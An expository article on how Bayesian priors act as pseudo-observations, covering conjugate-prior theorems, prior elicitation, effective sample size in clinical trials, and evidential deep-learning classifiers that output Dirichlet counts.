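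We can therefore infer someone's prior sample size from how she updates her estimate. If one new observation always moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward it, then a = 0.1 and her prior is worth nine observations. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) treats the theorem as a statement about forecasts, since her estimate of the mean is also her prediction for the next observation. Given the model, a linear rule for updating that prediction determines the whole prior.

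### Coins, bounded parameters and bus waits

The converse needs a different argument for discrete data, because whole numbers don't fill an interval. It fails for a single coin toss, which has only two outcomes. A straight line passes through any two points, so every prior gives a linear estimate after one toss.

The triangular prior with its peak at ½ is not a Beta, but after one toss it gives the same estimates of θ as Beta(2.5, 2.5), a prior worth five tosses: 7/12 for heads and 5/12 for tails. The two priors also agree after two tosses. After three, the triangular prior gives 0.311, 0.440, 0.560 and 0.689 for zero to three heads. The steps between these estimates are 0.129, 0.120 and 0.129, so they no longer lie on a line. Someone who saw only the first two updates would wrongly conclude that the triangular prior was worth five tosses.

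In general, linearity after n tosses constrains only the first n + 1 moments of the prior (the averages of θ, θ² and so on). Diaconis and Ylvisaker therefore required linearity for every n and proved that only Beta priors satisfy it. The same argument shows that only Dirichlet priors do when there are more than two categories. Diaconis and Ylvisaker gave a separate theorem for some models on the whole numbers, including the negative binomial, and noted that Johnson had already treated the Poisson. *Characterization of Conjugate Priors for Discrete Exponential Families* (Chou, 2001) extended the result to other discrete models, including the log-zeta and hyper-Poisson distributions.

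A bounded natural parameter space causes more serious trouble for reading n0 as a count. A flat prior over a bounded region is already proper, so n0 can be zero, and often negative. Hornik and Grün (2014) proved in *On standard conjugate families for natural exponential families with bounded natural parameter* that each such model has a cutoff between minus infinity and zero, above which every n0 gives a proper prior, whatever the other hyperparameter is. They conclude that a negative n0 cannot be interpreted as a prior sample size.

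Hornik and Grün also studied models built from distributions that look the same in every direction. If the parameter space is bounded and includes its boundary, the conjugate prior never gives a linear posterior mean, even when n0 is positive. The short proof above fails here because the prior density no longer falls to zero at the boundary, so a boundary term remains. Müller-Funk and Pukelsheim had earlier calculated a bias term of this sort. Hornik and Grün leave open whether some other prior could restore linearity in these models.

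Outside the exponential family, pseudo-observations are rare. According to *A Compendium of Conjugate Priors*, Darmois, Koopman and Pitman independently proved in 1935 and 1936 that, under regularity conditions, only exponential families have a fixed number of sufficient statistics for samples of any size. The theorem does not cover the uniform distribution from 0 to an unknown maximum L, because the distribution's range depends on L. Its conjugate prior is the *Pareto distribution*, with a density proportional to 1/L^(k + 1) for L above some minimum m. This prior acts like k observations, the largest of which was m.

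Suppose that waits for a bus are uniform between 0 and L minutes, and that the prior has k = 3 and m = 8. After a wait of 12 minutes, k is 4 and m is 12, and the imagined 8-minute wait no longer matters. After a wait of 5 minutes, or any other wait shorter than 8, k is 4 and m is still 8. The mean of L, km/(k − 1), rises from 12 minutes to 16 in the first case and falls to about 10.7 in the second. The prior still has a count, but we combine prior and data by taking the larger of m and the observed wait instead of a weighted average.

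### Two counts for a mean and a variance

The cook could calculate n0 = σ²/v because she knew how noisy her scale was. If σ² is unknown, the usual conjugate prior is the *normal-inverse-gamma* distribution, with hyperparameters γ, ν, α and β. Given σ², the mean μ is normal with mean γ and variance σ²/ν, so γ acts as the average of ν readings. The variance σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution, with a density proportional to (σ²)^(−α − 1) exp(−β/σ²).

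If an object's true weight is known, the likelihood of n readings is proportional to (σ²)^(−n/2) exp(−D/(2σ²)), where D is the sum of their squared errors. Multiplying the inverse-gamma density by this likelihood raises α by n/2 and β by D/2. The prior for the variance therefore acts like 2α readings with a sum of squared errors of 2β. Altogether, the prior contains ν pseudo-observations of the mean and 2α of the variance.

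When μ is unknown as well, n readings with average x̄ and a sum of squared deviations D around that average give these updates:

| Hyperparameter | After n readings |
|---|---|
| ν | ν + n |
| γ | (νγ + n·x̄)/(ν + n) |
| 2α | 2α + n |
| 2β | 2β + D + [νn/(ν + n)](x̄ − γ)² |

The last term in the update for 2β accounts for the difference between the two averages, as it would if we pooled two real samples.

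The general recipe has only one count, so it can produce only some of these priors. The natural parameters are now μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), and the summaries are x and x². An imagined sample of n0 readings, with average x0 and average squared deviation s0², has a likelihood proportional to

(σ²)^(−n0/2) exp(−n0[(μ − x0)² + s0²]/(2σ²))

The recipe treats this as a density over the two natural parameters. Converting it to a density over μ and σ² multiplies it by 1/(2σ⁶), so the power of σ² becomes −n0/2 − 3. In the normal-inverse-gamma density, the power of σ² is −α − 3/2, of which −1/2 comes from the normal part and −α − 1 from the inverse-gamma part. Matching the powers and the exponentials gives γ = x0, ν = n0, 2β = n0·s0² and

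2α = ν + 3

For example, four imagined readings with an average of 500 grams and an average squared deviation of 100 give γ = 500, ν = 4, 2α = 7 and 2β = 400. The expected value of σ² is β/(α − 1) = 80. Uncertainty about μ multiplies this by 1 + 1/ν, so the predicted variance of the next reading is 100, the same as in the imagined sample. This match requires 2α = ν + 3. If the cook changed 2α to 20 and kept the other three numbers, the predicted variance would fall to about 28.

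The difference between ν and 2α depends on the baseline. Starting from a density that is flat in μ and σ² would give 2α = ν − 3, and starting from one proportional to 1/σ² would give 2α = ν − 1. An ordinary sample doesn't change the difference, because n readings add n to both counts. After twelve readings, the cook's prior would have ν = 16 and 2α = 19, still 3 apart. So once the baseline is fixed, a prior with freely chosen ν and α usually won't correspond to any single data set.

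A prior that matches no single dataset may still correspond to several. For example, ν = 1 and 2α = 20 can come from two sets of readings. From the recipe's baseline, one reading of the bag gives ν = 1 and 2α = 4. Sixteen readings of a reference weight, whose true value the cook knows, then raise 2α to 20 without affecting ν. The cook now knows her scale well but knows very little about the bag's weight. The opposite imbalance can arise from a report that gives the average of 50 readings but not their spread, which adds 50 to ν but only 1 to 2α.

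Diaconis and Ylvisaker considered a related generalization, in which the prior gives different weights to different components of an observation. They found that linear updating of this kind is not possible in general. With unequal weights on each component, for example, M must be a sum of separate functions, one for each natural parameter. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, M is not such a sum, because it contains the term μ²/(2σ²), which involves both natural parameters. The normal-inverse-gamma prior stays closed under updating when ν and α are chosen separately, but the expected value of x² is then no longer the weighted average that the one-count prior would give. A neural network that outputs all four hyperparameters can usually return any such combination, including ones that no single sample could produce.

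## How is the count used to express a belief and to measure a prior's influence?

To turn someone's knowledge of a coin into a Beta prior, a statistician needs that person's best guess at θ and the number of tosses the guess is worth. Most people can supply the guess, but the number of tosses is harder because few have thought of a guess as equivalent to a quantity of data.

### Asking about imagined data

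The statistician I. J. Good suggested working backward from imagined data to the prior, which he called the *device of imaginary results*. The forum post *I need help* summarizes the version in a textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes. You start with a claim you doubt, such as a man's claim to be telepathic, and imagine evidence for it piling up until you would think it about as likely as not. You then run Bayes' rule backward to find the probability you started with. For example, if the man says he can foresee every coin toss, each correct call doubles the odds in his favor. If you would need 20 correct calls to reach even odds, your prior odds were about one in a million. Many people can say roughly when they would begin to wonder, even though hardly anyone could produce the prior odds by introspection.

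The same device gives a prior's sample size. Someone whose best guess for the probability of heads is 0.3 can imagine a series of tosses with 60% heads and ask herself how long it would have to be to move her guess halfway to 0.6, which is 0.45. At that length the prior and the tosses have equal weight, so if she answers ten tosses, her prior is Beta(3, 7).

In 1967 Robert Winkler described two ways of putting such questions to people. In the method of *equivalent prior samples*, the person names a sample that would have taught her as much as she already knows. In the method of *hypothetical future samples*, she gives her estimate m, hears about an invented sample of n tosses with a proportion p of heads, and gives a new estimate m′. Since m′ should be a weighted average of m and p, the prior's weight is

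n0 = n(p − m′)/(m′ − m)

If 12 heads in 20 imagined tosses move her from 0.3 to 0.5, then n0 is 20 × 0.1/0.2 = 10.

Winkler compared these methods with two in which people described the distribution of θ directly, and found that a person's distribution depended on the method. The formula suggests one reason, since a smaller revision gives a larger count. Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards had reported a year earlier that people revise their probabilities less than Bayes' rule requires. Someone who moves only from 0.3 to 0.4 after the 20 imagined tosses gets a prior worth 40 tosses. That prior gives even odds that θ lies between 0.25 and 0.35, while Beta(3, 7) gives the same odds for a range from 0.20 to 0.39. She might well choose the wider range if asked for it directly.

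The result also depends on whether she considers the size of the hypothetical sample. If she would say 0.5 both after 12 heads in 20 tosses and after 60 heads in 100, her first answer implies a prior worth 10 tosses and her second implies one worth 50. A statistician would notice this inconsistency only by asking both questions.

Later methods mostly asked people for something other than imagined data. Hahn's *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC* reviews several, including a 1971 procedure by Staël von Holstein that fits a Beta to a person's median and quartiles. Some methods still used imagined data. Garthwaite and Dickey's *An Elicitation Method for Multiple Linear Regression Models* (1990) includes revising opinions among the expert's tasks. In *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), Mikkola, Martin and colleagues judge that the field is still "fairly far"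 from having usable tools that would change how people build models.

### Predicting without a parameter

All these methods assume that the person has a distribution over θ. In work published in 1932, the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson derived pseudo-counts without one, using only assumptions about how a reasonable person predicts. Rudolf Carnap later developed the same rule in his inductive logic.

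Suppose a predictor has seen N outcomes in K categories, Nₖ of them in category k, and accepts two principles. First, the order of the outcomes does not affect the probability of a sequence. This is called *exchangeability*, a concept Bruno de Finetti introduced. Second, her probability that the next outcome falls in category k depends only on Nₖ and N, so we can write it as pₖ(Nₖ, N). We also assume that this probability is never zero and that K is at least three.

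Now compare two records of the same length that differ in one outcome, which belongs to category i in the first and category j in the second. The other categories have the same counts in both, so their probabilities are the same. The probabilities must sum to 1, so whatever category i loses, category j gains:

pᵢ(Nᵢ, N) − pᵢ(Nᵢ − 1, N) = pⱼ(Nⱼ + 1, N) − pⱼ(Nⱼ, N)

A third category can absorb the remaining outcomes, so Nᵢ and Nⱼ can vary separately. The two sides are then always equal only if both equal some constant c, which may depend on N. Each pₖ is therefore a linear function of Nₖ, which we can write as c(Nₖ + αₖ) unless c is zero.

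Exchangeability does the rest. Seeing i and then j must be as probable as seeing j and then i:

pᵢ(Nᵢ, N) × pⱼ(Nⱼ, N + 1) = pⱼ(Nⱼ, N) × pᵢ(Nᵢ, N + 1)

So the ratio (Nᵢ + αᵢ)/(Nⱼ + αⱼ) has to stay the same when N goes up by one. This can hold for all values of Nᵢ and Nⱼ only if the α's don't depend on N. Since the probabilities sum to 1, c must be 1/(N + S), where S is the sum of the α's, and

pₖ = (Nₖ + αₖ)/(N + S)

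This is the Dirichlet's predictive probability, although the argument didn't use a Dirichlet or an unknown θ. Carnap wrote λ for S and treated each value as a different inductive method. At λ = 0 the predictor repeats the observed proportions, and as λ approaches infinity she ignores the data, which is the excluded case c = 0. With only two categories, the first step fails because Nᵢ and Nⱼ can't vary separately, so one has to assume the straight line.

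The derivation also gives a meaning to some negative counts. When someone draws cards from a shuffled deck without putting them back, the probability that the next card is a heart is (13 − Nₖ)/(52 − N). That is Johnson's formula with αₖ = −13 and S = −52. The α's must be positive only if the sequence can continue forever.

Hill (1989), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference*, writes that after de Finetti and Johnson "there was little more to be said" about a known, finite number of categories, apart from the choice of prior. That seems too generous to the second principle. Suppose someone with one pseudo-count per face rolls a die ten times and never sees a one. By the formula, the probability of a one on the next roll is 1/16, whether the ten rolls were all sixes or spread evenly over the other five faces. Many people would give a lower probability after ten sixes,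 because they suggest a loaded die. That reasoning is sensible, but no fixed set of pseudo-counts reproduces it.

### The amount of evidence and its direction

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes separated the probability of a conclusion from the *weight* of the evidence behind it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. For a Beta belief, the mean a/(a + b) gives the probability, and the total a + b is a natural measure of the weight. Good used "weight of evidence" to mean the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is positive for evidence that favors a hypothesis and negative for evidence against it, so the two can cancel. They can't cancel in a total count, because heads and tails both increase it.

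Uncertainty about θ can rise even as the count rises. Someone who starts with Beta(1, 9) and sees a head moves to Beta(2, 9). Her count goes from 10 to 11, but the standard deviation of θ also rises, from 0.090 to 0.111, because the head surprised her. The standard deviation does tend to fall over many tosses, but anyone who reads a count as a measure of precision also has to take the mean into account.

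### A coin spun on its edge

Diaconis and Ylvisaker themselves raised the main objection to expressing beliefs as counts. In a 1985 paper they considered a coin spun on its edge instead of tossed. Small irregularities in the edge can make a spun coin strongly favor one side. A person who knows this, but has never spun this particular coin, may expect θ to be near 1/3 or 2/3 and think 1/2 less likely than either. Her belief then has two peaks, but a Beta with both parameters above 1 has only one, so no imagined record of heads and tails describes it.

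They replied by mixing conjugate priors. For example, she can give half her probability to Beta(10, 20) and half to Beta(20, 10). Each component still updates by addition, and its share of the probability changes according to how well it predicted the data. After three heads in ten spins, the components are Beta(13, 27), with a share of 0.89, and Beta(23, 17), with 0.11. Software for a textbook exercise on this coin, *coin.spin*, takes a table with one row per component, giving its share and its two parameters.

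A mixture keeps the arithmetic simple, but it no longer has a single count. Each component here is worth 30 tosses. The single Beta with the same mean and variance as the mixture is worth only about six, and it peaks at 1/2, where the mixture has a dip. How much new data add to the count also depends on the results. When we match a single Beta to the mixture again after ten spins, its count is about 19 if three spins were heads and about 11 if five were. So ten spins add about thirteen observations in the first case and fewer than five in the second, whereas they would always add ten to an ordinary Beta. The lopsided result adds more because it largely settles which side the coin favors.

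An example in Hahn shows the same effect with a real expert. She knew that a large share of students on a computer certification course usually did satisfactorily on a preliminary exam, but that in some classes very few did. Hahn divided the range of possible proportions into eight intervals and asked her to compare them in pairs, which took 28 judgments. The resulting histogram has a main peak between 65% and 75% and a smaller rise below 20%. A Beta with the same mean and variance is worth only about four students. Then 12 of 18 students did satisfactorily, and the posterior had a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.084. A Beta with that mean and standard deviation has a count of about 30, which is the 18 observed students plus about 12 from the expert's opinion. Her opinion counted for more than four students because the result ruled out the bad-class scenario, and the rest of her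 opinion was much firmer than the whole.

Mixtures can approximate almost any belief about θ, but each component adds a share and two more parameters for the expert to supply. Hahn doubts that the extra flexibility is always worth the extra effort, but notes that some of Staël von Holstein's subjects seem to have been trying to describe distributions that were not Betas.

### Measuring a prior's influence

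Someone who didn't supply the prior can also use its count to judge how much it affected the result. If a conjugate prior is equivalent to M observations and the data contain N, the prior contributed M/(N + M) of the information in the posterior. In a study of 55 patients, a prior equivalent to 45 patients supplies 45% of the information, and one equivalent to three supplies about 5%. In *Prior sample size extensions for assessing prior impact and prior-likelihood discordance*, Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2021) remark that readers would probably treat those two results quite differently.

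Most priors in applied work are not conjugate, so M is not simply one of their parameters. Morita and colleagues find it by looking for an imagined sample that would produce a similar distribution. For Beta(3, 7), where we already know the answer, their method goes like this:

1. Build a nearly empty baseline prior with the same mean, for example by dividing both parameters by 10,000.
2. Imagine m observations drawn from the prior's own predictions and update the baseline on them. Here m tosses contain 0.3m heads on average.
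3. Compare the curvatures of the prior and the updated baseline at the prior mean. The curvature is minus the second derivative of the log density, and it is larger when the density is more sharply peaked. For Beta(3, 7) at 0.3, it is 2/0.3² + 6/0.7², or about 34.5. For the updated baseline, it is (0.3m − 1)/0.3² + (0.7m − 1)/0.7² on average, or about 4.76m − 13.2.
4. Take the m that brings the two curvatures closest together. They are equal when m = 10.

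When a model has several parameters, one adds up their curvatures, and where the algebra is too hard a computer simulates the imagined data.

The number of observations a prior is worth depends on the likelihood as well as the prior. The switchboard manager's Gamma(6, 3) prior for the rate of calls is worth three observations if she records the number of calls in each hour, and six if she records the waiting time between calls.

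Morita and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the definition are arbitrary. They also tried measuring the curvature at the mode, comparing variances and using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and kept the version that best reproduced the sizes statisticians already accepted. This is reasonable for standard models, but it leaves no independent way to check the answer for a new model. They compare two methods on a dose-finding trial with six doses and a normal prior on each of two regression parameters. With prior standard deviations of 2, their method gives the prior a size of 2.3 patients. A cruder method, which fits a Beta to the probability of a toxic reaction at each dose and averages the counts, gives 1.3. With standard deviations of 0.5, the two methods give 37.1 and 18.2.

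### A trial of two cancer drugs

Their main example is a trial of gemcitabine and cyclophosphamide together in patients with advanced cancer. The model has six parameters: two for the toxicity of each drug alone and two for their interaction. Doctors had plenty of experience with each drug separately, but no clinical data on the combination. The prior comes out as follows:

| Part of the prior | Effective sample size (patients) |
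|---|---|
| First drug alone | 547.3 |
| Second drug alone | 756.8 |
| Interaction | 0.01 |
| Whole prior | 1.5 |

The prior as a whole is worth far fewer patients than either of its single-drug parts. Morita and colleagues explain this by picturing the probability of toxicity as a surface above a grid of the two doses. The surface is well known along the edges, where one dose is zero, but almost unknown in the interior, which the trial was going to explore. With 60 patients planned, a prior worth 1.5 patients would have much less influence than the data. The single-drug figures also help check the expert's answers. If she had based them on earlier trials with about 100 patients each, a count of 547 would show that she had claimed too much certainty.

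A prior can also be much stronger than it looks. Morita, Thall and Müller (2010), in *Evaluating the Impact of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Biostatistics*, reexamine an experiment on lung damage from ventilators in 38 newborn rabbits. One of the supposedly vague priors gave each effect and each interaction a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds scale. It carried as much information as data from 36.6 rabbits, nearly as many as the experiment contained. The part covering only the interactions was worth 96.1 rabbits and was centered on zero, so it would have pulled the estimate of any real interaction strongly toward zero. Increasing the standard deviations to 2 made the whole prior worth only 2.3 rabbits.

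### When the prior and the data disagree

These sizes depend on the prior and the model but not on the observed data, which is appropriate when planning a trial. But Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014) point out in *Being an informed Bayesian*, an earlier version of their paper, that a measure that doesn't depend on the data cannot reveal a conflict between the data and the prior. A prior centered in the wrong place can make an estimate worse, and they argue that its sample size should then be negative.

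M is the number of observations someone with the baseline prior would need to achieve the same error as the analysis, minus the actual number of observations. Error here means the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the posterior mean and the true value, averaged over data sets of the same size.

The cook from the previous section can serve as an example. Her belief that a bag weighed 500 grams, give or take 5, was worth four readings of her scale, and she took twelve. With a flat baseline, the method of Reimherr and colleagues gives:

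| True weight (grams) | Prior's error in prior standard deviations | Worth of the prior, M | Prior and 12 readings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 6.3 | 18.3 |
| 505 | 1 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 510 | 2 | −0.4 | 11.6 |
| 515 | 3 | −4.0 | 8.0 |

The prior is worth its nominal four readings when it is wrong by exactly one standard deviation, which is about how far an average of four real readings would typically miss. A prior that is exactly right is worth more than four readings. One that is off by more than about 9.6 grams does harm. If the bag really weighs 515 grams, the cook would do better to ignore her belief, because using it is equivalent to losing a third of her readings.

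M also falls as data accumulate, except when the prior is off by exactly one standard deviation. For the 515-gram bag, it drops from −4 after twelve readings to about −10 after a hundred, though the harm shrinks from a third of the data to a tenth. Reimherr and colleagues treat this fall as a sign that the prior and the data disagree, but it also appears when a prior happens to be close to the truth.

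In practice, the cook doesn't know the true weight, so she uses the estimate from the baseline analysis, which was 508 grams for her twelve readings. Her prior is then worth about 1.4 readings, and its share of the information is 10% instead of 25%. These numbers are rough because the average of twelve readings could easily be off by 3 grams. Reimherr and colleagues say they want to know whether a prior's contribution is nearer 5% or 30%, and consider greater precision pointless.

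One test of the method used data from 55 patients, 18 of whom had a particular form of lupus. The model predicted the disease from a blood measurement, with a widely recommended "weakly informative" prior on the slope. The prior had as much influence as data from two to six patients, so the label was accurate. But this count depends on the chosen measure of error, and squared error changes when the parameter is expressed differently, for example as an average waiting time instead of a rate.

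### Definitions that disagree

Even the methods that ignore the observed data don't always agree. In 1996 Bertrand Clarke proposed finding the imagined data that would bring a reference prior as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the prior in question. For a coin the reference prior is Jeffreys's Beta(1/2, 1/2), so Beta(3, 7) is worth nine tosses, while the method of Morita and colleagues gives ten. The difference again comes only from the choice of baseline.

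Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *Predictively consistent prior effective sample sizes* (2020). They argued that after N observations, the posterior should be worth N more observations than the prior, on average over the data sets that the prior predicts. They showed that existing definitions fail this test outside the standard models. Their own definition divides the curvature of the log prior at each θ by the Fisher information in a single observation, and averages the result over the prior. On average, each new observation adds its Fisher information to the curvature, and so adds exactly one to the count. For Beta(3, 7), the count is again ten.

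The definitions give very different counts for the coin on its edge, whose prior is a mixture of Beta(10, 20) and Beta(20, 10). The method of Morita and colleagues measures curvature at the prior mean, which is 1/2, at the bottom of the dip between the two peaks. The density curves upward there instead of downward as it would at a peak, so the closest match is a sample of zero tosses, though Morita and colleagues had left mixtures for future work. Matching the mean and variance gives six tosses, and the definition of Neuenschwander and colleagues gives about 21. If someone already knew which side the coin favored, their prior would be just one of the two components, which is worth 30 tosses.

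## How does a classifier come to output pseudo-counts?

A coin has one θ, and every toss adds to the same two counts. A classifier of handwritten digits needs separate class probabilities for every image, because one smudged digit may be a 3 or an 8 while the next is plainly a 1. Each image could have its own Dirichlet prior, but there would be almost no data to update it, because a training set normally contains an image only once, with a single label, and doesn't contain the new images the classifier will be used on. Evidential classifiers replace the updating with a neural network, trained on many labeled images, that takes an image and returns the K concentration parameters of a Dirichlet distribution for that image.

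The method's name comes from Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. They start with an ordinary classifier and replace its softmax layer with a function that never returns a negative number, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. The K outputs are the *evidence*, eₖ, and the other quantities follow from them:

- concentration parameter of class k: αₖ = eₖ + 1
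- total count: S = e₁ + … + e_K + K
- predicted probability of class k: αₖ/S
- belief in class k: eₖ/S
- vacuity: K/S

The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. In a ten-class example from Sensoy and colleagues, the belief in one class is 0.8 and the other beliefs are zero. The vacuity is then 0.2, so S is 10/0.2 = 50 and the evidence for that class is 40. Its predicted probability is 41/50, or 0.82.

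Three possible outputs with three classes show what vacuity adds to a prediction:

| Evidence | Concentration parameters | Predicted probabilities | Beliefs | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (9, 0, 0) | (10, 1, 1) | 0.83, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| (3, 3, 3) | (4, 4, 4) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 |

A softmax classifier would give the same output for (0, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3). Vacuity differs between them, but it is the same for (9, 0, 0) and (3, 3, 3), which lead to very different predictions. Like Keynes's weight, it measures only the amount of evidence, so a user also needs the predicted probabilities.

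### What came from subjective logic

The terms and formulas come from *subjective logic*, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed in the 1990s for reasoning with incomplete beliefs. It builds on *Dempster–Shafer theory*, in which a person can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. Belief assigned to the set of all possibilities means "I don't know". An *opinion* in subjective logic consists of a belief in each possibility, an amount of uncertainty, and a *base rate* for each possibility, which is its probability without any evidence.

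Every opinion corresponds to a Beta or Dirichlet distribution. For a yes-or-no question, Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, uses r and s for the numbers of "yes" and "no" observations and adds a prior weight W, normally 2. The belief in "yes" is r/(r + s + W), and the uncertainty, which he also calls "vacuity of evidence", is W/(r + s + W). Eight observations of "yes" and none of "no" give a belief of 0.8 and a vacuity of 0.2. With equal base rates, the matching distribution is Beta(9, 1).

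Sensoy and colleagues kept this translation, with equal base rates and W = K, which gives the 1 in eₖ + 1, but they changed the source of the counts. Jøsang's r and s are numbers of observations. Subjective logic has no rule for turning an image into such a number, so in an evidential classifier that step depends entirely on training.

The counts (3, 3, 3) and (9, 0, 0) differ in what later work in subjective logic calls *dissonance*, or conflict between beliefs. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) lists dissonance separately from vacuity.

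### Training a network to output evidence

The training data give the correct class of each image but never the correct amount of evidence. The loss must therefore determine the evidence indirectly. Sensoy and colleagues imagine drawing class probabilities at random from the predicted Dirichlet and measuring their squared distance from the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The average of this distance has a closed form. If pₖ is the predicted probability αₖ/S and yₖ is the label, it is

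Σ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)

The first sum is the prediction error, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet. Two other losses, based on logarithms, produced excessively high beliefs in tests.

This loss decreases with more evidence even when the evidence doesn't improve the prediction. It is 0.83 for (0, 0, 0) and 0.72 for (3, 3, 3), whatever the label, because the predictions are the same and the variance is smaller with more evidence. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the loss to favor less evidence for images that the network can't classify, so they added a penalty on misplaced evidence. To compute it, they reset the correct class's concentration parameter to 1 and take the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting Dirichlet from the uniform one. For (3, 3, 3), the penalty is 1.02, which raises the total to 1.74, so (0, 0, 0) now has the lower loss. For (9, 0, 0), the penalty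 is zero and the total is 0.06 if the label is the first class, but the total is 3.85 if the label is either of the others.

Sensoy and colleagues illustrate the penalty's purpose with a large circle in an image, which suggests a zero but also appears in some sixes. If such sixes are rare in the training data, a network can lower its overall loss by treating the circle as strong evidence for a zero. The penalty discourages this. Its weight rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data, because a full penalty from the start could push the evidence to zero before the network had found any useful patterns.

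The penalty applies to every training image, including those the network classifies correctly. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, object that a badly written 3 may look like an 8, so some evidence for the 8 is appropriate. The penalty also makes the total count depend on how ambiguous an image is. Thousands of similar training images with mixed labels should give a high count and an even prediction, like (3, 3, 3), but the penalty pushes the evidence down. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, found that the total count reflected how often the network misclassified each class. For some text classifiers, the total count alone predicted the class about as accurately as the classifier itself. A low count can therefore come from aleatoric uncertainty as well as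 from ignorance.

Zero evidence can also stop the network from learning from an image. When all K values entering the ReLU are negative, a small change in them leaves both the evidence and the loss unchanged, so the image has no effect on the network's parameters. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, proved that images with zero evidence have no effect under any of the usual output functions, although an exponential function gives a stronger learning signal when evidence is close to zero. With ReLU and the squared-error loss, their network reached only about 36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. That was nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary classifier.

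The early results on simpler images were encouraging. When Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated a handwritten 1, a softmax network classified it with high probability as a 2 and later as a 5, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees. But when they compared their method with others, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, because the other methods had no vacuity. So those comparisons didn't test the total count separately from the prediction.

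More recent results are worse. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Two kinds of evidential classifier did worse than an ordinary network at choosing which predictions to withhold and were among the worst methods at detecting out-of-distribution images.

### Prior Networks

*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) proposed a method that specifies the total count directly. Malinin and Gales noticed that an ordinary classifier already gives a Dirichlet if we treat the exponential of each class's score as a concentration parameter. The mean of this Dirichlet is the softmax output. Adding a constant to every score multiplies the total count but leaves the softmax output unchanged. Ordinary training depends only on the mean, so it leaves the total count undetermined.

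Malinin and Gales therefore give the network a complete Dirichlet as the target for each training image. The target for a familiar image has a large total count, nearly all of it in the correct class, while the target for an out-of-distribution image is the uniform Dir(1, …, 1). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the network's output, and in some experiments they add the usual classification loss.

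They chose the large total by hand, using 1,000 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), and 100 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). These totals set how sharp the network's output should be on familiar images. They can't represent the amount of training data, because the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets had 55,000 and 50,000 images.

The method also requires examples of unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, inputs. Malinin and Gales generated artificial images for the digit classifier and used CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 classifier. They tested the CIFAR-10 network on photographs from another collection, TinyImageNet, and measured how often an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. The Prior Network scored about 94%, compared with 89% for an ordinary classifier. The penalty of Sensoy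 and colleagues needs no unfamiliar examples, but it also doesn't directly train the network on how to treat images outside the training set. Davies and colleagues found that the link between total count and class was weak or absent in methods trained with out-of-distribution examples.

### Vacuity and mutual information

Malinin and Gales also measured uncertainty by *mutual information*, which is based on entropy. Entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, is largest when all classes are equally likely. The mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. It measures how much learning the true class probabilities would, on average, reduce our uncertainty about the label.

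In natural-log units, it is 0.265 for (0, 0, 0), 0.070 for (9, 0, 0) and 0.079 for (3, 3, 3). Vacuity treats the last two outputs as equally uncertain, while mutual information puts (3, 3, 3) slightly higher. The difference is small because mutual information also depends mainly on the total count. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, show that it is approximately half the sum, over the classes, of the variance of each class's probability divided by its mean. For a Dirichlet, that variance is pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1), so

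mutual information ≈ ½ Σ (1 − pₖ)/(S + 1) = (K − 1)/(2(S + 1))

For large S this is nearly equal to (K − 1)/(2S), the form that *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives. Vacuity, K/S, is then larger by a factor of 2K/(K − 1), which is three for three classes and close to two when there are many. When the counts are large and the number of classes is fixed, the two measures rank images in nearly the same order.

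With small counts, vacuity and mutual information can disagree about which input is more uncertain. Evidence of (8, 0, 0) gives a higher vacuity than (3, 3, 3), 0.27 against 0.25, but a slightly lower mutual information, 0.077 against 0.079.

The disagreement can be much larger when some concentration parameters are below 1. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to the MNIST digits, in both training and testing, and tried to distinguish the noisy digits from characters in an unfamiliar set. Mutual information from the Prior Network scored 22%, which means it usually ranked the familiar digits as more uncertain. *Differential entropy*, which measures how evenly the Dirichlet's density is spread, scored 99.8%.

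A likely explanation is that similar noisy digits had different labels, so they had sharp targets for different classes. The single Dirichlet that best fits such targets can have parameters below 1, with most of its density near the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability. Its total count can be smaller than that of the uniform Dirichlet, even though the network has trained on many such digits.

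### What does the evidence count?

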